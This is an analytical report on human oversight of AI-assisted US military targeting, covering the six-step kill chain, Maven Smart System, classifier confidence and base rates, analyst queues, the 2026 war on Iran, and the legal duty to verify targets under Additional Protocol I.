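# Human oversight of machine-speed targeting: confirming targets, validating assets and keeping control of faster engagement

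## How a target is found, checked and struck

Targeting is the military work of choosing what to attack, matching each target with a weapon and judging the result. The US armed forces follow a written procedure, most of which covers the steps before anyone fires. Analysts identify an object. Operations officers, with a lawyer's advice, check that the law and their orders allow an attack on it. Planners pick an aircraft, missile or gun, and a person with the authority approves the strike. Since 2017 the Pentagon has used artificial intelligence for parts of this work, first to search video and satellite images for targets and later to rank the weapons to use against them. Software can now produce candidate targets faster than a staff can look at them, which puts pressure on every check people make afterwards.

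### Planned targets and sudden ones

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual for all the US services, divides targeting into two categories, mainly by time. Deliberate targeting covers targets a staff knows about early enough to plan for. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff give the usual lead time as 24 to 96 hours in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a US Army War College paper. Dynamic targeting covers targets that turn up or change during the operation, usually within the current 24-hour period.

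Buildings and vehicles can each be either deliberate or dynamic targets, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*. Planners can often schedule a strike on something that moves, and a bridge can become a dynamic target if enemy troops reach it sooner than planners expected.

Both categories involve the same steps, but dynamic targeting leaves less time for each. As a result, according to the Air Force manual, planners give less thought to fuse settings and the direction of attack, may have to divert an aircraft that carries the wrong bombs for the job, and have less time to arrange support such as the jamming of enemy radars. Lowrance and colleagues expect more targets to be dynamic in a war against a large modern army, because many of its vehicles will have moved since planners last saw them.

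### One truck, six steps

US doctrine has six steps for dynamic targeting: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Officers call this sequence the "kill chain". In an invented example, a satellite photographs a truck carrying a missile launcher beside a farm building one morning.

To *find* the truck, an analyst once had to spot it in the image. Now a computer-vision program can scan the image first and mark whatever resembles a military object. According to *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, an article about a US Army corps that has tested such software for years, the programs pick out missile launchers, towed artillery, radars and ships, and the whole staff sees the marks on their screens in real time. A mark makes the truck an "emerging target", which means only that it deserves a closer look. The staff can pursue it at once, pass it to the planners who handle deliberate targeting,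 keep watching or drop it. If they find they must not hit it, they can put it on the no-strike list.

In the *fix* step, officers in an air operations center determine what the truck is and exactly where it is. They point more sensors at it, which may mean pulling a drone off another job. They want a positive identification, meaning one based on observed characteristics such as the vehicle's shape or electronic emissions. They also estimate how long the truck will stay put, since that sets the time available for everything else. Software can help by combining readings from several sensors on one map.

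Then the staff *track* the truck, keeping it in view until the strike is over. A program can follow a vehicle through hours of video that would tire a person. If the truck drives into a tunnel and the sensors lose it, the staff will probably have to repeat the fix and perhaps the find as well, because the truck that comes out the other end may be a different one.

Most of the decisions fall in the fourth step, called *target*. Operations staff check that an attack would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement (the standing orders on when forces may fight). They consult the no-strike list and estimate the harm to civilians. They choose the asset, meaning the weapon, aircraft or unit for the job, after weighing range, fuel, weather, munitions and enemy defenses. *Trusting AI* (Pfaff, Lowrance and colleagues, 2023) described the choice of asset as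 a future use for AI in the corps it studied, which then used AI mainly for detection. By 2026 US commands had software that ranks the candidate assets.

Who approves the strike depends on the target. The Air Force generally gives the authority to whichever command post has the best information about the situation and direct communication with the shooter. In the Army, the approver may be a targeting officer in a fires cell, the staff section that directs artillery and other strikes. If the likely harm to civilians or their property exceeds a set threshold, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

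To *engage*, the staff send the order to the pilot or gun crew, who must receive and understand it. Identification continues during this step. If a family walks out of the farmhouse and climbs into the truck, this is the last chance for someone to notice and call off the strike. In the final step, the staff *assess* whether the weapon hit, what it damaged and whether to strike again. The first look normally gives too little information to justify another attack, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff allow one after a confirmed miss.

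### How a classifier arrives at its number

The program that marked the truck is an image classifier, a neural network that has learned from labeled examples to tell certain kinds of object apart. It passes the pixels through many layers of arithmetic to produce one raw score for each of those kinds. The raw scores can be any size, so a final operation, softmax, converts them into confidence scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1.

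Suppose the raw scores are 4 for a missile launcher, 2 for a fuel tanker and 1 for a bus. Softmax raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and divides each result by their total, 64.7. The screen shows "launcher, 84 percent". The tanker gets 11 percent and the bus 4, so the launcher's two-point lead over the tanker in raw score has become a sevenfold lead in confidence.

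Lowrance and colleagues treat such a score as the probability that the object is there, which is reasonable only under certain conditions. Softmax divides 100 percent among the kinds of object on the list, so a drilling rig that matches none of them may still get a high score for one. The scores also depend on the network's training data. Pfaff and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on pictures of tanks in the desert, which will probably make a mistake when given a picture of one partly covered in snow. Scores are calibrated if, for example, answers scored at 84 percent are right about 84 percent of the time. Someone has to measure this by comparing scores with known answers under similar conditions.

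A classifier can mark a drilling rig as a launcher (a false positive) or miss a real launcher under camouflage netting (a false negative). If engineers lower the score needed to raise an alert, the program catches more launchers but also flags more drilling rigs. A classifier can also find a real target but misidentify it, such as by mistaking one model of tank for another, which may matter less.

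People reviewing what the software has flagged can reject a false positive, but they aren't shown the targets it missed, such as the launcher under the netting, which can still fire. The only remedy Lowrance and colleagues see for missed targets is to have analysts spot-check the raw images without any cues from the software.

### Maven

The best-known American software of this kind came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017. Analysts were then spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video, the Pentagon's AI chief told Congress (Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*), and the project first aimed to build a program that would alert them when something of interest appeared. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, replaced it and built the Maven Smart System, the platform through which most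 users now use the project's AI. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the platform draws yellow boxes around possible targets in live video. A user can select one, compare the available assets by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result, all in the same program. It has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, in the words of the Pentagon's AI chief (Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports about twice as many users as Congress had been told of in May. US forces relied on the system in the 2026 war on Iran, where it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

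### Three places for a person to check

A process like this has three natural points for human review. After the detection, an analyst can open the image and judge whether the object in the yellow box is a launcher. After the software proposes an asset, an officer can check that the weapon suits the target and that using it will not put civilians or friendly troops at more risk than the commander will accept. Just before the engagement, a person gives or refuses final approval for the strike.

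These checks require different evidence. The analyst needs the picture, and ideally other pictures of the same place. The officer who checks the asset needs to know what the weapon does, what stands near the target and where friendly units are at that moment. The War College paper notes that existing fire-control software can test a mission against protected zones on the map, but that leaders usually ask the airspace managers anyway, probably because they doubt that the software has the latest positions. The person who gives final approval has to weigh all of this, relying mostly on what others, or the software, have put on the screen.

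Lowrance and colleagues reserve final approval for people in every case. At the two earlier checks, an automatic controller would decide how much human inspection each target gets.

### Who is in the loop

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the Army developed the Maven Smart System, describes Maven as "an AI-based decision-support system". Such software finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the decision to fire to a person. An autonomous weapon, once someone has switched it on, selects and attacks a target with no further human decision. An example would be a drone that searched the farmland by itself and dived on anything it classified as a launcher.

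People debating such systems often classify them by the human's role. With a person *in* the loop, the process stops until that person approves. A person *on* the loop watches a process that continues unless they intervene. If nobody can intervene between the machine's choice and its action, people are *out* of the loop. These labels fit single steps better than whole systems. Under the least supervised setting in the War College design, software would detect the truck and choose the asset while people watched. They would be on the loop for those steps, but an officer would still be in the loop for final approval.

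In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) drew on courses, exercises and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners to argue that public debate had focused on the wrong thing. People select targets over several phases, long before a weapon is involved, and she estimated that intelligence staff do about 85 to 90 percent of targeting work. An army could therefore keep a human decision before every shot and still hand most of the selection to machines, which makes the line between decision support and autonomous weapons less reassuring than it first appears. Ekelhof did not think a loss of control was inevitable. She argued that better information might give people more control than before, if armed forces thought hard about how the new tools change the staff's work.

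The software has meanwhile moved closer to carrying out strikes. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect all its sensors, weapons and commanders), a former senior defense official said the Maven Smart System could in theory become a platform for "doing targeting off of it, rather than just coming up with targets" for people to review, which the official called "a big deal." A person would presumably still fire the weapon. An analyst with ten minutes to study the picture of the truck can compare it with last week's, ask for a second sensor or telephone someone who knows the area, but with only ten seconds can do little more than glance at the yellow box. The officer who checks the weapon and the one who approves the strike face the same limit, and it is unclear what any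 of these checks can still accomplish when the steps before them get faster.

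## What machine speed is and how many targets people can check

An analyst may have ten minutes or ten seconds to check a picture of a truck, depending on how many other pictures are waiting and how soon the truck may leave. "Machine speed" usually means a pace of detection or decision that computers set and that people cannot follow case by case. But officials who say AI has made targeting faster may mean any of three quantities. Time per target is the interval between detecting the truck and hitting it. Targets per day is the output of the whole organization. Pace relative to the enemy depends on whether the strike arrives before the truck's crew can fire and drive off.

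A force can do well by one of these measures and badly by another. If each target takes three days to prepare, but staff work on 3,000 at a time, the force can strike 1,000 a day. Doubling the staff could double that number, but each target would still take three days. A force that needs an hour per target is fast against an enemy that moves once a day but slow against one that moves every twenty minutes.

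### What the published figures measure

Probasco reports that in exercises, the XVIII Airborne Corps used roughly 20 people to match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the Iraq War, which had more than 2,000 staff. Retired Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led Maven's development at the corps, has given a more modest figure of one-tenth of the manpower for planning an operation on the scale of the Iraq War, according to Hvylya, a news site summarizing an investigation by The Economist. The two claims cover different tasks, so they may both be right. Neither measures how many wrong targets a smaller staff would let through.

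Army leaders also hope that firing units will one day make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to strike or dismiss. If a cell of 20 did all of that work, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

The Pentagon's figures for time per target are harder to interpret. Its AI chief, Stanley, told Congress in May 2026 that the time needed to "synchronize targeting" in the Middle East had fallen from weeks to hours, and that targeting timelines had shrunk "from days into seconds". He did not say when either interval starts or ends. Synchronizing presumably means coordinating aircraft, weapons and timing, which is different from checking a target. The figure in seconds can hardly cover the whole targeting cycle, since a missile's flight alone usually takes longer.

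The journalist Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the Maven Smart System could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. She also warned that people were losing the ability to cross-check the results.

The best evidence on targets that US forces struck comes from the war on Iran. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defense institute RUSI, suggests that the strikes were new in their scale and pace. According to CSIS, US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System. The Kurdish news outlet Rudaw reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander, counted nearly 2,000 after just under 100 hours. His headquarters, US Central Command, put the total at about 6,000 in *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) and more than 11,000 in *Operation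 Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 over 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. These totals give the following daily averages, after rounding.

| Time since the war began | Targets struck so far | Average per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 hours | 2,000 | about 320 |
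| 13 days | 6,000 | about 450 |
| 29 days | 11,000 | about 310 |
| 38 days | 13,000 | about 220 |

The opening day was exceptional because the United States and Israel chose when the war began, so their staffs could have prepared much of that day's target list in advance. The day's thousand strikes are therefore not evidence that anyone found, checked and approved a thousand targets in a day.

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, a July 2026 article in Foreign Policy In Focus, gives a figure of 13,500 US strikes and links to a Reuters story from March. But Reuters reported "thousands" of strikes over three weeks at the time, and a March story could not have counted strikes for all 38 days. Strikes and targets are also different units. An Israeli official reported more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets, nearly two per target, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The White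 House count of 13,000 targets has a clearer origin, but it covers only the first phase of the war. US forces were bombing again by late July, and Singh (2026), in *US military says it completed 13th consecutive night of strikes on Iran*, described raids lasting more than two hours.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much work careful checking would take, though not of how long people actually spent on it. An hour of one analyst's time for each of 13,000 targets comes to about 340 hours a day over the 38 days, or 43 people working eight-hour shifts. The opening day's list would have needed 125 such shifts. The real requirement would be some multiple of these numbers, because several people have to look at each target and analysts also spend time on candidates they reject. But Cooper said more than 50,000 troops were taking part, so the number of strikes alone did not force anyone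 to rush the checks.

The shortage of time is more likely to arise earlier, when software produces many more candidate targets than anyone will strike. Stanley described a different limit at a conference in May, where he said his biggest fear was whether the Pentagon's computing power could keep up, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*. Peak daily use of the platform's language models had risen about 45-fold.

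### When detections outrun the analysts

Lowrance and colleagues call the problem the "human bottleneck". Satellites could scan the area around an enemy base, and software could find thousands of possible targets in the images within seconds, but every one would then have to wait for an analyst. The War College paper gives no figures for this queue, but a hypothetical example shows how it works.

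Suppose the software detects 600 objects an hour, and ten analysts each take three minutes to check one. Each analyst checks 20 an hour, so together they check 200, and the backlog grows by 400 an hour. After six hours, 2,400 detections are waiting. At 200 an hour, a new detection at the back of the line will wait 12 hours.

A bridge will still be in place after a 12-hour wait, but a launcher that moves every half hour will not. With 600 objects detected an hour and analysts able to check 200, the wait for a new detection reaches half an hour after only 15 minutes. If analysts work in order of detection, they would check only the first 150 of the 3,600 objects detected in six hours within half an hour of detection. If they took the newest first, they would check 200 objects an hour promptly but would probably never check the other 400.

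The command could keep up with the software by finding 30 analysts instead of ten to check its results, but tripling the staff would give up some of the labor saving that made the software attractive. Checking those results is still a much smaller job than searching all the images, which hiring more analysts could never have made possible without the software. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

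The ten analysts could instead spend one minute on each picture. They could probably still reject an obvious drilling rig, but they would have little time to check anything beyond the picture. Israeli officers in Gaza reportedly spent only seconds on some approvals.

The remaining option is to check a third of the detections and let the rest through. The War College controller would do roughly this, using confidence scores and the commander's risk tolerance to decide which detections skip inspection. In this example, 400 detections an hour would go forward unchecked. If 5 percent of them were wrong, 20 false targets an hour would reach the next step.

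The queue may also move to final approval. If all 600 detections reached that stage and each took one minute, they would keep ten officers busy without a break. To handle this, Lowrance and colleagues would give several officers the authority to approve strikes and let a busy cell pass targets to another.

Even matching capacity to demand isn't enough, because detections don't arrive at regular intervals. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, they arrive at random and the checks vary in length. For a single analyst, the average time from a detection's arrival to the end of its check is then

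W = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

An analyst who can check 20 pictures an hour and receives 10 will finish each one, on average, six minutes after it arrives. The average delay rises to 12 minutes at 15 pictures an hour, half an hour at 18 and an hour at 19, although the check itself still takes only three minutes on average. At 20, the average delay keeps growing for as long as the shift lasts. Delays build up because an analyst who has nothing to check at nine o'clock can't use that time on a burst of detections that arrives at ten.

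Ten analysts who share one queue do better, since each new picture goes to whoever is free. At 190 detections an hour, 95 percent of their capacity, the average time is about eight minutes instead of an hour. At 199 it rises to about an hour again. A satellite pass would cause longer delays than the model predicts, because it would deliver hundreds of detections together. If 600 arrived at once, even 30 analysts would need an hour to check them all. A command that wants prompt checks therefore has to pay for analysts who are idle part of the time, even though this will look wasteful on quiet days.

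### The case for shrinking the checks

Advocates of speed want to cut the checks instead of adding staff. They argue that both sides are running the same targeting cycle, each looking for the other's launchers, and that whichever side finishes first wins. They conclude that the human checks have to shrink because people are the slowest part of the cycle.

Lowrance and colleagues come close to this argument when they write that US forces must strike thousands of targets a day, faster than the enemy can strike back, though they still want a person to give final approval. The argument also fits the Army's official goal of "decision dominance", which its chief of staff defined in a 2021 paper as the ability to sense, understand, decide and act faster than an adversary. In March, Cooper said of Iran that AI helped leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react", according to O'Connor (2026),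 in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

The claim about the enemy is true of two artillery forces within range of each other. It was partly true in Iran, whose drones and missiles hit back at US forces and at commercial data centers in the Gulf. But the White House list included 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base as well as 1,500 in its air defenses. A radar crew may be trying to shoot down the aircraft attacking it, while a factory poses no immediate threat.

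Urgency varies in the same way. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers and moved before US forces could hit them. Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), by a US Army officer who works with AI, presents this as the kind of failure that faster targeting can fix. The example is strong, but it doesn't apply to planned air strikes. According to *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, US forces still use a 72-hour timeline for planning each day's flights. If an aircraft won't take off until the day after tomorrow, cutting an analyst's check from three minutes to one won't make the bomb arrive sooner. CSET suggests that AI could shorten the timeline itself. Until it does, analysts usually have time to check fixed targets for longer.

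### Does the faster side win?

In a duel between two guns, the faster one often wins. Showing that the same is true of whole wars takes more argument, and Pfaff, one of the controller's designers, now has doubts about the emphasis on speed. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, argues that the advantage goes to the side that adapts faster, which may not be the side that decides faster.

Pfaff draws on John Boyd, the US Air Force colonel who described combat as a repeating loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Pfaff emphasizes orienting, the step in which people make sense of what they have observed, whereas military writers often conclude that the quicker loop wins. In Boyd's view, any mental model of the enemy becomes less accurate over time, and survival depends on tearing it down and building a better one. A staff that goes through the loop quickly with an outdated model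 will make the same mistake more often.

He also borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle, such as what type of vehicle is in a picture, has a right answer that more data and computing can help find. They may not help with a mystery, such as what the enemy intends. In Pfaff's example, software detects armored vehicles spread across a valley in an odd pattern. The soldiers suspect a feint, or a screen for something more valuable such as air defenses, so they look for radio signals and supply traffic that would fit one explanation or the other. A staff interested only in speed might have struck the vehicles without finding whatever they were protecting.

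The war on Iran gives Pfaff's view some support. By most measures the United States had the faster targeting cycle, yet nine months after the war began Iran was still attacking US forces and the few oil tankers still using the Strait of Hormuz. In July, Cooper told Washington that his list of targets "had been mostly exhausted", according to sources cited by Axios. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. The war counts against the idea that being faster is enough, but one war can't establish that more deliberate targeting would have worked better, since the United States may have set itself goals that bombing could not achieve.

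Pfaff's distinction has limits, though. Adapting faster is also a kind of speed, and in the valley example the software saves the soldiers hours of searching, which gives them time to test their guesses. Understanding a Scud crew's habits helps little if the strike always arrives late. The two views differ most over how a staff should use the time that software saves. A staff that aims to decide faster moves on to the next target, while one that aims to adapt spends some of that time finding out what the last strikes did.

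That work takes up the same analysts' time. More strikes in a day mean more results to assess, and a staff that falls behind on assessment won't learn which of its assumptions were wrong. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". He said AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up the old errors.

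### Are people the slowest part?

People were slow at targeting mostly because of clerical work. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said in a March 2026 interview that before such software people spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. His figures are surely rough, and CSIS quotes them to describe the old way of working, not as a measurement. Still, they suggest that most of the time savings come from faster gathering. If a target once took 100 minutes, software that did all the gathering would cut that to three. Reducing the analysis to one minute would save only two more. The staff could instead triple the analysis to nine minutes and still finish eleven times as fast as before.

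Target processing doesn't seem to have limited the US campaign in Iran either. If Manson's figure of 5,000 targets a day is right, the software could handle about fifteen times as many as US forces struck on an average day. Something else limited the pace, perhaps the supply of aircraft and weapons, the human reviews or a shortage of worthwhile targets. Shorter reviews would have sped up the campaign only if the reviews were the limit.

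Observers of the war disagree about how much review there was. The Army officer writing in Global Security Review says analysts verified the intelligence, lawyers reviewed it and commanders made the decision, and rejects the claim that anyone approved strikes in seconds without meaningful review. Feldstein says the time for review was "exceedingly small". Neither says how many minutes it took. The officer worries that people will increasingly endorse what the software recommends instead of challenging it, which could happen even when they have plenty of time.

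The argument for reducing checks is strongest when delay is deadly. Lowrance and colleagues give the example of artillery protecting troops who are about to be overrun, where a commander might reasonably accept more risk of error. Even then, a force could first try gathering data faster, prioritising the most urgent detections or keeping more analysts on duty. It also has to allow for an enemy that speeds up in response, since two fast forces can provoke each other. If a factory is due to be struck in two days, an analyst can spend the full three minutes, or thirty, checking it without delaying the strike.

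## Confirming that a target is legitimate

An analyst needs to know what to look for, even with thirty minutes to check a target instead of three. Confirming a target means answering four questions. Is the object what the software labeled it? Is it a lawful military objective? Is the information about it still true? Who else is there?

A classifier might label a truck beside a farmhouse a "launcher" with a score of 84 percent. That score helps to establish what the object is, but not whether it is a lawful target, whether it is still there or whether an attack would harm civilians. A correctly labeled launcher might be a museum piece with no military use, and an army ambulance is a military vehicle that the law protects. The image may be three hours old, and a family may be asleep in the farmhouse, where the camera can't see them. A better classifier would mislabel fewer objects, but it would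 not answer these other questions.

According to Ekelhof, NATO's procedure for planned targets starts with vetting, in which staff check that the intelligence about a target is correct and that the target performs the function analysts think it does. They then ask whether an attack would be lawful and would serve the commander's objectives. They also consider how politically or culturally sensitive the target is, what harm to civilians is likely and what would happen if the target were left alone. Software that recognizes objects helps with part of the vetting.

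To find out who else is near a target, staff need local knowledge, such as when a market opens or where displaced families have gone. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth abolished "civilian environment teams" and other mechanisms for limiting harm, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The Pentagon's civilian-protection center lost most of its employees, gave up a database of records and was building an AI assistant to speed up the work, according to an unreleased Pentagon report described in The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). Such an assistant can search only records that someone has kept. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, report that US forces have killed hundreds of noncombatants since the cuts and that the backlash may lead to a partial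 restoration. These reports do not prove that the cuts caused any particular death.

### What the law requires

The most detailed written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty reprinted in the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010). Under Article 57, anyone who plans or decides on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and that the treaty doesn't prohibit attacking it.

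Article 52 sets two conditions for an object to be a military objective. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must also offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank in service normally qualifies by its nature, a bridge may qualify by its location and a hotel full of soldiers by its use, but the museum's launcher meets neither condition.

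If it is unclear whether the enemy is using a school, a house or a place of worship for military action, Article 52 of the treaty also requires attackers to presume that it is not being used that way. Article 50 requires them to consider anyone whose status is in doubt a civilian.

The treaty had 174 parties in June 2024 (ICRC, 2024). The United States and Iran signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed it, so the treaty itself did not bind any of the three when they went to war in 2026. They are still subject to customary law, the rules that states generally follow because they consider them binding. Most governments and lawyers count the duty to verify among those rules. Whether the rules also include the presumption of civilian status is "unsettled", according to two West Point law professors, Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*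 (2023).

The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, first published in 2015, originally denied that there was any presumption that people and objects are protected. The Pentagon thought such a presumption would demand more certainty than combat allows and would encourage enemies to hide among civilians. It reversed its position in July 2023, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Caroline Krass, then the department's top lawyer, described this as a legal duty in Articles of War's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023). She added that the law still allows commanders to act "at the speed of relevance", and that the manual does not necessarily reflect the views of the whole US government. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, noted in September 2023 that an Army legal handbook rejected the presumption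 for objects as a matter of law.

Nasu and Watts criticized the new wording as broader than the treaty's, because it applies even when nobody has any doubt. They asked how soldiers would apply it consistently as the pace and scale of targeting increased. They also explained in Articles of War that the treaty rule covers only objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, which leaves out most vehicles and communications facilities. Britain applies the rule only when there is "substantial doubt", and Norway's military manual weighs the doubt against the consequences of not attacking. The treaty doesn't set a percentage of certainty required for a lawful attack.

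A rule for doubtful cases also does little to prevent mistakes made with confidence. An analyst who reads "barracks" in a database may have no doubt, even if the building became a school years ago. The treaty's presumption would then not apply, and only the duty to verify would require anyone to check how the building is used now.

That duty requires only what is "feasible", which governments usually interpret as what is practicable in the circumstances. A gun crew under fire can check very little, while a staff planning to bomb a factory in two days can check a lot. The staff would have trouble arguing that a second look was impossible because the software had produced so many other targets. If software saves time gathering data, more verification arguably becomes feasible.

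### Why most alarms can be false

A classifier with low error rates can still be wrong about most of the objects it flags if real targets are rare. Suppose a satellite image shows 10,000 objects, of which 100 are launchers. The classifier detects 90 percent of the launchers and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of everything else. It will flag 90 launchers and 99 other objects, such as drilling rigs and fuel tankers, so fewer than half of its alarms are correct.

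In general, if *b* is the share of objects that are real targets (the base rate), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are correct = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

With these numbers the result is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0099), or 48 percent. If only ten of the 10,000 objects were launchers, the same software would flag nine of them along with 100 other objects, and 8 percent of its alarms would be correct. The percentage would fall because there were fewer launchers to find, even though the software's error rates were unchanged.

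Confidence scores have the same weakness. Suppose engineers trained and calibrated a classifier on pictures, half of which showed launchers. A score of 84 percent then means odds of about 5 to 1 that an object is a launcher. If the classifier searches an area where one object in 100 is a launcher, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of even, and the same score means odds of about 1 to 19, or a 5 percent chance that the object is a launcher. The screen still shows 84 percent. Engineers can correct for this if they know roughly how common launchers are in the area, but in a war they may have to guess.

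A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose a different sensor examines the 189 flagged objects, with the same error rates as the classifier but independent errors. It will confirm 81 of the 90 launchers and about one of the 99 false alarms, so nearly 99 percent of the remaining objects are real targets. It will also miss nine launchers, in addition to the ten the classifier already missed.

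Now suppose the second check is another look at the same image. If the drilling rig resembles a launcher in that image, it will still resemble one the second time. In the worst case, the second look gives the same answer for every object and removes no false alarms. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which the second check repeats the first answer for half of the objects and is independent for the other half.

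| Checks completed | Launchers confirmed | False alarms remaining | Share that are launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| Plus an independent check | 81 | 1 | 99% |
| Plus a check that repeats half of the answers | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| Plus a check that repeats every answer | 90 | 99 | 48% |

Even the half-independent check leaves 50 times as many false targets as the fully independent one. A staff that counts the reviewers of each target could report two checks in all three lower rows.

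### What makes evidence independent

Two checks are independent if the cause of a mistake in one is unlikely to cause the same mistake in the other. A painted wooden launcher can look real on camera. A heat sensor might show no engine heat all day, unless the decoy's builders put a heater inside. An intercepted radio message could also help if it isn't part of the same deception.

A second AI model may not provide an independent check on the first. Pfaff and colleagues suggest running several models at once to catch errors, which would work best if the models had different training data. If they all learned from pictures of tanks in the desert, they may all make the same mistake about a tank in the snow. Pfaff and colleagues also warn that an enemy could alter a tank so that a classifier labels it a truck, and mention an experiment in which a small piece of tape on a stop sign caused self-driving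 cars to read it as a speed limit. An analyst might spot such a trick, since people and software tend to misread pictures for different reasons. But the analyst's check is less independent if the screen already shows the software's label, such as "launcher", because people tend to accept a machine's answer.

Several staffs reviewing a target can also all miss the same error. In the process Ekelhof describes, targets go through working groups and a board where legal, political and military advisers question the choice of target. If they all rely on the same database entry and it is wrong, adding more reviewers may not reveal the error. Two intelligence reports may also come from a single informant. Asking where each piece of evidence came from takes little effort and helps show how many pieces are independent.

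Software that combines evidence from several sensors can also hide disagreement between them. In *Ethical Human-AI Agent Interface Considerations*, a presentation from the Air Force Institute of Technology, Couch and Miller (2025) propose a cockpit display to help pilots tell friendly, neutral and enemy aircraft apart. For each sensor, the display shows how strong the evidence is for and against an identification, and how much remains unknown. In one example, the combined result is "enemy", but the pilot can see that some sensor evidence supports "neutral". The pilot can then decide which sensors to rely on, or look for more information.

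A single score can't show these distinctions. A combined score of 50 percent might mean that one sensor has strong evidence that an aircraft is hostile and another has equally strong evidence that it isn't, or that both have detected almost nothing. Someone needs to explain the conflict in the first case and get a better look in the second. The presentation proposes a design but doesn't report a test of whether it improves pilots' decisions, and reading three values per sensor presumably takes longer than reading one.

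### Dates and no-strike lists

How quickly information about a target goes out of date depends on the target. Suppose a launcher stays in one place for half an hour on average and is equally likely to leave at any moment. The chance that it is still there falls to 72 percent ten minutes after it is seen, 37 percent after half an hour and 14 percent after an hour. Even a perfectly accurate identification of the launcher from an hour ago is therefore poor evidence for a strike now.

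Buildings change more slowly, but records about them can be years old. If one building in 200 changes its use each year, about 50 out of 2,000 five-year-old records will be wrong. An analyst who checked a small sample would find very few errors, but a force that struck all 2,000 buildings in the first days of a war could hit dozens whose use had changed. Old information is common at the start of a war because preparing targets can take many months. Ekelhof therefore describes target development as continuous, with staff updating the intelligence until the strike.

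People checking a target can judge whether the information about it is current only if they can see when someone last observed each important fact. A database may instead show when someone last edited the entry, even if the edit only corrected the coordinates. The attached photograph may also be newer than the report that identified the building as a headquarters. Software could use the observation dates to reject a target automatically until someone had looked again, with a limit of minutes for a launcher and perhaps weeks for a building.

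Armed forces also keep no-strike lists, which record places they must not attack, such as hospitals, schools and religious sites. A separate restricted list covers lawful targets that need special care or permission, such as a military office beside a clinic. Software can compare a proposed target with both lists almost instantly. Because the comparison uses map coordinates rather than the object's appearance, it can still prevent a strike if the classifier mistakes a hospital generator for a radar.

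But a no-strike list includes only the protected places that someone has found. A clinic that opened last month in a private house is probably missing from it, but the law still protects the clinic. Finding no match therefore doesn't confirm that a target is legitimate. The list and the target database may also share an error. If both still describe a school as part of the military base it once belonged to, comparing them won't reveal the mistake. Press reports blame outdated intelligence for the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026.

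### Training classifiers on protected objects

As another safeguard, Pfaff and colleagues propose adding illegitimate targets to the classifier's training data. A network trained only on military categories can label a school bus as a tank or a truck but never as a school bus. With the added data, it could produce a result such as "80 percent tank; 10 percent school bus". Even if a commander were willing to accept an 80 percent chance of a tank, the 10 percent chance of a school bus would give the staff a reason to look again.

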